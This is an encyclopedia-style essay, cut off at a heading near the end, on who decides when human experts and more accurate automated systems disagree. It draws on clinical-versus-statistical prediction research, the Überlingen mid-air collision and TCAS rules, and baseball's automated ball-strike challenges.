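# Disputes over authority at work between human experts and AI systems that outperform them

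## Who decides when an expert and a more accurate machine disagree

Disputes over authority between human experts and AI systems arise when the two judge the same case differently and their organisation can act on only one judgement. They have come up in cockpits, hospitals, courts and hiring offices, on sports grounds, at an insurer and on ride-hailing platforms. The problem is older than AI. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) responded to colleagues who held that formulas and professional judgement complement each other and so never compete. They gave the example of an equation that predicts an applicant named Jones will do well in dental school, while the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that Jones will do poorly. The school cannot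 both admit and reject Jones, so somebody has to decide which prediction it follows.

Authority is the recognised power to settle which course an organisation takes when judgements differ, and it is separate from accuracy. An organisation may give no authority to a machine that predicts better than every member of a committee, or give authority to a machine whose accuracy nobody has established. Some of the systems in these disputes have not been shown to outperform the experts. A deference rule sets whose judgement people follow when expert and machine disagree, and an override is a person's decision to act against the machine's output.

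### Degrees of machine authority

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, define authority separately for each action: a participant may have permission to recommend but not to approve, or to stop a piece of work but not to redirect it. On this view a machine can hold more or less power over the same decision. At the dental school, the software has the least power when it only gives advice, which the committee is free to ignore. The school could instead make the prediction a default, so that a member who wants to reject Jones has to write down why. It could require the committee to follow the prediction, or let the software send the offer letter before anyone has opened the file. Or the committee could decide every application unaided, and the software could rule only on appeals from rejected applicants, which may be few, with no one able to overrule it.

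The move from advice to default is easy to miss because the rules and expectations around the system change, while the screen may look the same. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, trace the authority of machine outputs to delegation and organisational rules, which can operate even where the system has no understanding of its role. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, classes a recommending system as a manager where the institution expects staff to follow the output and justify any departure, and as an assistant where checking and overriding the output is part of ordinary professional practice. The study also found a more awkward arrangement, in which the system made the decision and the worker had to explain it to the customer.

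Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the AI's authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process, and it raises or lowers the AI's weight as evidence about the AI comes in. If the AI recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares, the validated process recommends 40%, and the AI's weight is 0.25, the fund holds 45% in shares. This is a sensible way to handle quantities, but it does not help with a yes-or-no decision such as whether the school should admit Jones.

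Many workers would not hand over the decision. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of software developers, most respondents accepted AI-produced work but kept the power to approve it. For design and for work involving other people, most wanted AI only to make suggestions.

### Formal and real authority

The power to approve may amount to very little in practice. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at the start, and at least one of them would be very bad for the boss. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss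 picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss knows that a blind choice could go badly wrong, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided that their interests overlap to some degree. Let *B* be her gain from her favourite project and *c* the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *c* × *B*

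In an invented example, a boss learns the facts in 20% of decisions and her subordinate in 90%. The boss has formal authority over every decision but real authority in only 20%. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9) she approves what the subordinate proposes, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. Urgency lowers *E*, the boss's chance of learning the facts, and so does overload, since a boss with too many matters to watch cannot study each one. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

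Software can take the subordinate's place in Aghion and Tirole's model. A claims reviewer who signs off hundreds of outputs in a shift, with no time to look into any of them, has formal authority but little real control over the decisions. The model fits imperfectly, though, because their main argument for delegating is that a subordinate who cannot be overruled works harder, and a program has no such motive. The effort that matters here is the human's, which may fall as the machine improves.

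Software can also gain real authority before anyone approves anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to systems that choose which options managers see and how to frame the trade-offs between them. The managers keep the formal sign-off, but the system has already done much of the choosing. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval has substance only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. Without these powers, the person may still be blamed for an outcome they could not control.

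### The record of formulas against experts

Psychologists and sociologists compared experts with formulas long before modern AI. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. By Grove and Meehl's account, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, while the tally covered everyone.

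Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 such comparisons. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie. One comparison tested college counsellors against an equation that used only a student's aptitude test score and school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted the grades of female students about as well as the equation did, and those of male students less well.

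In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a much larger count in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Their meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies, found that formulas and other mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The upper figure matches Grove and Meehl's summary of the same project, in which 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about equal and 8 favoured the clinicians. To count as favouring either side, a study had to show a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct.

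The clinicians lost even though they had all of the formula's information and more in a majority of the studies, and the formula never had more than they did. Experience and years of training made little difference. The clinicians' eight wins did not cluster in any one field, which disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where experts could do better.

This is strong evidence about average accuracy in predicting health and human behaviour. It does not show that any particular AI product is more accurate than an expert. Each product needs its own test, and in nearly half of the studies the expert and the formula were about equally accurate. The studies also compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and overrides it only occasionally.

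### Private information and the arithmetic of overrides

Meehl gave the standard example of when to depart from a formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should set the formula aside. The broken leg is private information, meaning a fact about the case that the expert has and the machine lacks. It is unusually good private information because nobody doubts it and it almost settles the question. Most of experts' private information is weaker. The college counsellors, for example, had impressions from interviewing each student, but these did not help them do better.

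Counting right answers shows whether overrides help. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the expert and the machine are both right in 740, only the machine is right in 160, only the expert is right in 60, and neither is right in 40. Always following the machine gives 900 right answers, compared with 800 for always following the expert. The two disagree only in the 220 cases where exactly one of them is right, because when both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they have given the same answer.

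The expert is right in 60 of the 220 disagreements, or about 27%. If the expert overrides the machine in 50 of them chosen at random, about 14 overrides will be right and 36 wrong, a net loss of about 23 right answers. If the expert chooses cases well enough to be right 70% of the time, 35 overrides will be right and 15 wrong, a net gain of 20.

| What the expert does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
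|---|---|
| Never overrides | 900 |
| Overrides in 50 disagreements picked at random | about 877 |
| Overrides in 50 disagreements and is right in 70% of them | 920 |
| Overrides in all 220 disagreements | 800 |
| Overrides only in the 60 where the expert is right | 960 |

So a less accurate expert can still improve on a more accurate machine, but only by knowing when to step in.

These sums treat a wrong override as costing exactly what a right one saves, which is often untrue. Let a right override save one unit, let a wrong one cost *k* units, and let *p* be the share of overrides in which the expert is right. The average gain per override is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when

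*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents (*k* = 1), the expert must be right in more than half of disagreements to justify overriding. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%. If it does only a quarter as much, the threshold falls to 20%, and the expert in the example, who is right in 27% of disagreements, should override every time despite being the worse judge overall. The direction of the override matters for the same reason. An inspector who grounds an aircraft that the software has cleared risks a delay and may prevent a crash, while one who clears an aircraft that the software has flagged may avoid a delay but risks a crash. A workplace may well need a different deference rule for each.

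Grove and Meehl suggest that where clinicians say they beat the formula by using some extra kind of data, researchers can try adding it to the formula. This may improve the next version, but it doesn't settle a current case in which the clinician and the formula disagree.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selection

In practice, people do not decide by this arithmetic, and they can override the machine too often or too rarely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, as when a programmer merges AI-written code without reading it because an automated check raised no warning. The developers in *You Shall Not Pass!* kept control of code review, security checks before a merge and decisions about which tests to run, partly to guard against such complacency. Keeping the approval step does not by itself prevent automation bias, because the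 bias occurs at that step. In the worked example, an expert who approves everything gets the machine's 900 right answers but misses 60 errors that the expert's own judgement would have caught.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Dixon notes research showing that people rely on algorithms too little after seeing them make mistakes. Grove and Meehl encountered a different form of aversion in clinicians who accepted the research but said that it did not apply to them personally. They replied that if only one or two of the hundred clinicians in 20 five-person studies beat the formula, a clinician who has never kept a record of predictions and outcomes has no grounds for claiming to be one of those two. Their explanation for the objection, "professional narcissism", is harsh, but their remedy is simply to have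 someone count how often the clinician's predictions are right and wrong.

The tally can mislead because overridden or appealed cases are not a random sample, so their error rate differs from the overall rate. This effect is known as selection. Grove and Meehl faced it when choosing studies for the meta-analysis. Some researchers had let clinicians reserve judgement on cases they found difficult while requiring the formula to predict for everyone. Grove and Meehl left those comparisons out, since the clinicians might have won only because they skipped the hard cases. In the worked example, when the expert overrides well, the machine is wrong in 70% of the overridden cases but only 10% of all cases. A manager who audited only the overrides would conclude that the machine was usually wrong.

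### Should a better judge's view replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers debate a version of this problem that concerns belief. If a source is reliably better than you at a certain kind of question, should its answer replace your own reasons or be weighed alongside them? Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate about human authorities to AI. The replacement view is called preemptionism, because the authority's verdict pre-empts whatever you would have thought.

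The case for replacement rests on track records. If the machine is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by copying it. Mixing in your own evidence risks lowering your accuracy towards what it would be without the machine, as the random overrides do in the worked example. Bishop and Trout make a similar argument from research on statistical prediction. They hold that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and that they should sometimes hand over their caseload to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to work out.

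Lange raises several objections. An authority can miss something that the less expert person knows, and a machine's strong record may lead its users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A machine that is going wrong may give none of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that a human expert often gives. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis also gives up one set of reasons without receiving another.

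Lange proposes instead that the user treat the machine's output as one weighty reason among others. The user would defer by default, except in four situations: the question is outside the field where the machine has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that plausibly did not factor into the machine's output. Lange thinks weighing reasons this way keeps experts' skills in use and provides a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values.

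The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. An expert who weighs everything properly, but knows only the two track records in a disputed case, would put the odds that the machine is right at 160 to 60. With equal stakes, this expert follows the machine in every disagreement, just as a preemptionist would. Weighing changes the decision only when the expert knows something particular to the case, as in Lange's fourth situation and Meehl's broken leg example.

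A preemptionist can fairly reply that this exception is so broad that the rule would rarely apply. An expert who has met the patient or interviewed the applicant nearly always has some reason that the machine did not consider, and the counsellors' results suggest that such reasons are often worth little. But an expert told never to look for exceptions will miss the real ones, and may in time lose the skill to spot them. Argument alone cannot settle how often experts can tell a real exception from a hunch. It varies with the job and the time available. A doctor reading a scan may have an hour to weigh the machine's answer, while a pilot has seconds.

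## The Überlingen collision and the rule that pilots obey the warning system over the controller

Airline pilots normally fly where air traffic controllers tell them to. Most airliners also carry a collision warning system that can direct the crew to climb or descend, and occasionally its order contradicts the controller's. The crew then has about half a minute to choose. Until November 2003, international rules did not make clear which order to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew over southern Germany followed the controller while another followed its warning system. Their aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

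### How TCAS II works

Both aircraft carried TCAS II, a version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Few people would call it AI today, because it follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, but it raises the same problem of authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, explains how TCAS works. Each airliner has a transponder, a radio that automatically answers queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The TCAS computer on one aircraft queries the transponders of others up to 40 nautical miles ahead. It gets the other aircraft's bearing from the direction of the reply, its distance from the time the reply takes, and its altitude from the content. It then calculates the time until the two aircraft are closest.

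At cruising height, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" when the estimated time to the aircraft's closest approach drops below 48 seconds. On this traffic advisory, the pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready to act, but not manoeuvre yet. If the time drops below 35 seconds and the aircraft are still on course to pass too close, the computer issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". When both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Each crew should start to respond within five seconds and aim for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that does not separate the aircraft, the computer can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

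In 2002, the controller's screen did not show advisories from the warning system, TCAS. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), nobody had yet activated the link that would send them to the ground automatically. A controller learned of an advisory only if the crew reported it by radio, at the moment the crew was busiest. International rules required controllers to stop directing a crew once it had reported an advisory, but they could still give a contradictory order before then. The controller also had older information than TCAS, which recalculated every second, while the radar screens in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds.

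### Zurich on the night of 1 July 2002

One aircraft, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The other, a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Although they were over Germany, the Zurich control centre of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, was responsible for keeping them apart.

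Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one was resting in a lounge out of calling distance, a practice Skyguide's management had known about and tolerated for years. The other worked two screens and two radio frequencies, and spent much of the last five minutes before the collision on a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians modifying the centre's computers had switched off the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting paths, and he did not know it was off. Their work also cut the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup phone system was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe, who got an alert just over two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to ring Zurich and never got through. Extra staff were in the Zurich control room to help with the technical work, but nobody had told the Zurich controller why they were there.

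Johnson (2004) wrote *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. He argued that the BFU had paid too little attention to how managers should assess the risks of such an upgrade beforehand. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier incidents with similarities to this one.

### The last minute

The BFU reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and a memory chip from the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Fifty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's commander saw the other aircraft, and his display showed no difference in altitude. Six seconds later, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". The Boeing's copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory.

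Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. He should have given that order about a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated. The Tupolev's pilot in command, an instructor in the right-hand seat, told the pilot flying to descend, and the pilot flying pushed the control column forward.

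At that moment, 36 seconds before the collision, both TCAS computers issued resolution advisories. The Tupolev crew heard "climb, climb" and the Boeing crew "descend, descend". The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls, switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and started down. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on this flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. "He is guiding us down," the instructor replied, meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" An audible conflict alarm went off in Zurich with 32 seconds left, but nobody in the room noticed it. Three seconds later the controller repeated his order because the crew had not acknowledged it, and the discussion in the cockpit ended.

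Twenty-two seconds before the collision, the Boeing's advisory strengthened to "increase descent". The controller then told the Tupolev crew about traffic at 36,000 feet, ahead and to their right, but the Boeing was ahead and to their left, and already well below that height. At 13 seconds the Boeing crew reported a "TCAS descent", but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and did not hear them. At eight seconds the Tupolev's advisory strengthened to "increase climb", and the copilot again said the instruction was to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

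TCAS II could in principle have reversed the advisories, but its designers wanted to prevent frequent changes of direction and allowed a reversal only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude, so they did not meet that condition.

### What the crews' manuals told them to do

The Tupolev crew had reason to think the controller came first. Their flight manual described keeping a lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but its table of procedures listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a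 controller's clearance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in one document and put its warning against contrary manoeuvres in an annex of mostly technical specifications.

The Boeing crew had a clearer manual and had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, which the Tupolev crew had not done because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. The BFU believed that the Tupolev crew would have climbed if the controller had not given his order first, seven seconds before the advisory.

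The appendices to the report, the BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include objections from three of the states involved. Russia argued that the Tupolev crew could not follow the advisory because they were already at 35,500 feet, with the controller reporting traffic above them. This helps explain why they kept descending, but they were still at about 36,000 feet when they first heard "climb", and the controller did not mention the other aircraft's height until some 16 seconds later. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was registered, objected that the findings made the accident look like a failure by individuals whose working conditions and lack of support had set them up to fail.

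### The near-collision in Japan

A very similar conflict had nearly killed far more people 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo was converging with a DC-10 of the same airline, with 677 people on board the two aircraft. The controller gave the wrong flight number and told the 747's crew to descend. *JAL near collision report released* (The Japan Times, 2001) reports that the warning system then told the crew to climb, but the pilot kept descending. The Tupolev's crew later did the same. The DC-10's captain followed his own warning system's advisory, which was also to descend.

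The 747's captain avoided a collision by putting his aircraft into a steep dive, which injured 88 passengers and 12 crew. Aviation Safety Network says the aircraft passed 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally and 20 to 60 metres apart vertically. In daylight, the pilots could see each other's aircraft well enough for a last-second dive to work. The Überlingen crews saw only lights against a dark sky and could not judge the other aircraft's height or path from them.

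The encyclopedia article *2001 Japan Airlines mid-air incident* says that Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, the same month as the Überlingen collision. They asked ICAO to make clear that the warning system's advisories always take precedence over controllers' instructions. Germany's BFU made a similar recommendation that October, and ICAO changed its rules in November 2003.

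### Why a half-followed rule is worse than either consistent one

Since 2003, pilots have had to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller orders otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. This rule is close to the strongest of the degrees of machine authority set out earlier that still leave a person at the controls.

At Überlingen, it mattered more that both crews follow the same source of instructions, either the controller or the warning system, than which one they followed. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so if the Boeing's captain had also ignored his advisory and stayed level, the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If both crews had followed their advisories, responding after five seconds and then climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute,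 the gap would have been about 1,500 feet.

| Tupolev crew follows | Boeing crew follows | Approximate vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory (climb) | Advisory (descend) | 1,500 feet |
| Controller (descend) | Controller (stay level) | 1,100 feet |
| Advisory (climb) | Controller (stay level) | 700 feet |
| Controller (descend) | Advisory (descend) | None |

Suppose that each crew independently follows the advisory with probability *q*. In an encounter like this one, the fatal combination then has a probability of:

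*q* × (1 − *q*)

This is zero if every crew obeys the advisory or every crew obeys the controller. It peaks at 25% when crews are evenly split, and is still 9% when 90% follow the advisory. If one airline taught its pilots to obey TCAS while other airlines taught theirs to obey controllers, some encounters could therefore become more dangerous.

The previous section calculated the effect of overrides as if each decision were separate. Here the result of an override depends on what the other crew is doing. A pilot may have a good reason to distrust an advisory and still cause a collision by going the other way, because the other crew's advisory works only if this pilot complies.

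Even if following either rule consistently would have prevented the collision, ICAO needed a reason to prefer TCAS. The BFU argued that an advisory comes only when the controller's separation has already failed or is about to, and that no time remains to discuss it. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft directly, without relying on a free radio channel or an attentive controller. Nobody justified the choice by testing TCAS and controllers on the same encounters to see which was more accurate. TCAS can fail, though, and each aircraft had only one unit and could legally fly for up to ten days with it out of order.

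### Exceptions and later versions

The rule does not apply in every situation. The Tupolev's manual gave ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS, because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft can still fly the crew into the ground. TCAS also restricts its advisories at low heights. On the Tupolev it gave no "increase descent" advisory below 1,450 feet, and no resolution advisory at all below 900 feet when descending or 1,100 feet when climbing. These limits reduce its protection around airports. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's pilots had received a traffic advisory, but they were too low for a resolution advisory. TCAS does not detect aircraft without a working transponder at any height.

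A more contentious exception is when the crew can see the other aircraft. In 2001 the FAA's guidance excused crews from following an advisory if they were sure they could see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, advises pilots to follow the advisory even then.

After Überlingen, engineers changed the reversal logic in version 7.1 of TCAS II so that it can detect when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending and reverse the advisory given to the crew that is complying. Pilots must also obey the advisories of TCAS II's successor, ACAS X, which replaces much of the hand-written logic with a table computed in advance. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move, how pilots are likely to respond, and how much worse a collision is than a needless alert. A computer then works out which advisory has the best expected outcome in each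 situation, and the aircraft looks up the answer in the stored table.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow the rule much less reliably than its wording suggests. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. The results depended heavily on how compliance was defined, as shown by the figures in SKYbrary's summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

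| | Standard industry method | Method allowing for the aircraft's starting motion |
|---|---|---|
| Flown as required after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Flown as required after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

Pilots who obey the advisory can still fail the eight-second test. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute at the expected acceleration, and so misses the limit by 0.1 seconds. An aircraft that was climbing fast when its crew heard "descend" may still be going up after eight seconds, even though the pilot has started to respond. The 34% figure is therefore a poor measure of deliberate disobedience. The 12-second figures are harder to explain this way, since on both methods almost half of crews still had not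 done what the advisory required.

For coordination between aircraft, the share of crews that move opposite to their advisory matters most, and estimates of 1% and 17% have very different implications. The researchers could not determine which estimate was more accurate without data from the aircraft. Both aircraft received advisories, as at Überlingen, in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters, so in the other 84% a disobedient crew was not upsetting a second crew's advisory. Even so, correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it.

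The researchers did not look into why pilots failed to comply, but training may be part of the reason. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots involved in such events reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The airline association IATA planned to add compliance measures to its data dashboard in 2025 so that participating airlines could track their own crews. TCAS has had formal authority over the controller since 2003, but in practice the pilot flying the aircraft still decides whether to follow it.

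### Blame and prosecutions

German law barred the BFU from assigning blame or liability. The agency named two immediate causes, the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. It also listed contradictory regulations and Skyguide's failure to keep its workstations staffed as systemic causes. Press coverage was less careful to separate cause from blame. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* assigned blame to both the lone controller and the Tupolev's pilots. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* identified Skyguide as the most widely criticised party, and the company accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

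In February 2004, before the report was published, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision went to the controller's home and killed him. In September 2007 a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received one-year suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. Most of those convicted were therefore people who had let one controller work alone, rather than people who had handled the two aircraft.

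Japanese prosecutors, by contrast, charged the trainee controller who had confused the flight numbers, together with his supervisor. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, but a higher court convicted them in 2008 and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the suspended sentences in 2010. The Japanese pilot who had flown against his advisory was not on trial. At the time of the flight, international rules had not settled whether he should obey it.

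### Software that moves the controls

One response to poor compliance is to automate the manoeuvre. Airbus fitted its A380 and A350 with equipment that can fly the required climb or descent automatically, partly because it worried that pilots would react late or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested ways to improve compliance in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. They found that an automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance but made compliance much worse for crossing climbs, in which an aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude.

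The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of giving software control without a sound basis for it. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. The pilots tried to counter it but failed, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed, and no rule about when to defer to it could have helped them. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, limits MCAS to one activation per event, and keeps its force low enough for pilots to overcome with the control column. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

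### AI tools for air traffic controllers

The main American AI project for air traffic control in 2026 works hours or months ahead of a possible conflict. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA has awarded Air Space Intelligence an $875 million contract for a system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART). Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines already use the company's software to help plan flights. The dispatchers were sceptical at first, and an airline manager said it took a while to persuade them that the software was only a decision aid. Critics doubt that a tool for one airline's dispatchers will scale to all US airspace.

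SMART predicts traffic and weather and looks for places where too many flights will converge. In April 2026, Travel Tomorrow quoted US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that a controller would learn of a possible conflict up to two hours ahead and could then change one aircraft's path slightly. The aviation magazine FLYING reported plans to introduce SMART in September 2026, starting with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, while Travel Tomorrow reported that a first version would arrive in 2027.

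Controllers still make the final decision. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated. By Duffy's description, they will have far more time to question a suggestion than the Tupolev's pilots had. But they will need enough colleagues on shift to use that time, and the software may already have influenced an aircraft's route and departure time before the aircraft appears on a controller's screen.

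## Baseball and tennis officials whose calls a tracking system can reverse

Air traffic controllers will keep final authority over SMART, but baseball umpires have lost it on ball and strike calls. In Major League Baseball (MLB), the umpire still judges every pitch, but since the start of the 2026 season, a player who disagrees has been able to appeal to a camera system, whose ruling is final. Professional tennis has allowed similar appeals since 2006. Where a ball went is a physical fact, so officials can seldom justify a different call by citing information the cameras lack.

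### How the cameras and the challenge rules work

If a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above the plate. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and one that misses is a "ball". Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

Both sports use Hawk-Eye, which films the ball from several positions at once. Each camera's image gives a line on which the ball must lie, and the ball is where the lines from different cameras cross. Software repeats this calculation for each frame to reconstruct the ball's path. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) traced in *Inside Baseball* how MLB built its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) on 12 high-speed Hawk-Eye cameras.

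The ABS strike zone is an upright rectangle, 17 inches wide, across the middle of the plate. Its bottom edge is at 27% of the batter's standing height and its top edge is at 53.5%. For a batter six feet tall, it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle, so the ball's centre can pass almost an inch and a half outside it.

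Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), on MLB's public data site. They must do so immediately, without help from managers or teammates. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team that enters an extra inning with none left gets one more. After a challenge, the stadium screen shows an animation of the pitch and the strike zone for about ten seconds, and the call stands or changes. As at the dental school mentioned earlier, the software decides only appeals, and nobody can overrule it.

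### The 2026 results and the umpires' error rate

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, about 4.35 per game, and 5,686 of them (54%) overturned the umpire's call. The full-season figures in the table come from the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), and the earlier figures come from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026).

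| Who challenged | Overturned by mid-June (4,452 challenges) | Overturned in full season (10,557 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 53.3% | 54% |

Blum (2026) reported in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* that the success rate of challenges rose to 59% (71 of 121) in the first 25 games of the postseason. The sample is too small to show that players had become better at challenging calls.

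Players challenge only when they suspect a mistake, so challenged calls are more likely to be wrong than other calls. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 figures from Umpire Scorecards, a website that grades every umpire in every game. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 96% depending on the umpire, which means umpires got 4% to 9% of all their calls wrong.

By a rough estimate, players get between a sixth and two-fifths of umpires' mistakes corrected. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed more than four million ball and strike calls from 2015 to August 2026, or about 150 per game. At the 2025 error rates, an umpire would get between 6 and 14 of those wrong, and players have just over two calls reversed per game. An early tally puts the share of mistakes corrected near the bottom of the estimated range. Deseret News (2026) reports that an X account called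 Umpire Auditor found 850 missed calls in the first week of the season, 155 of them overturned.

The overturn rate also depends on who is challenging. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75. William Contreras of Milwaukee, who challenged more than any other catcher, won 57%. The gap comes much more from how the two men choose their challenges than from the quality of the umpires. If every catcher chose as carefully as Realmuto, the overturn rate would rise without umpires making more mistakes.

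### When a challenge is worth spending

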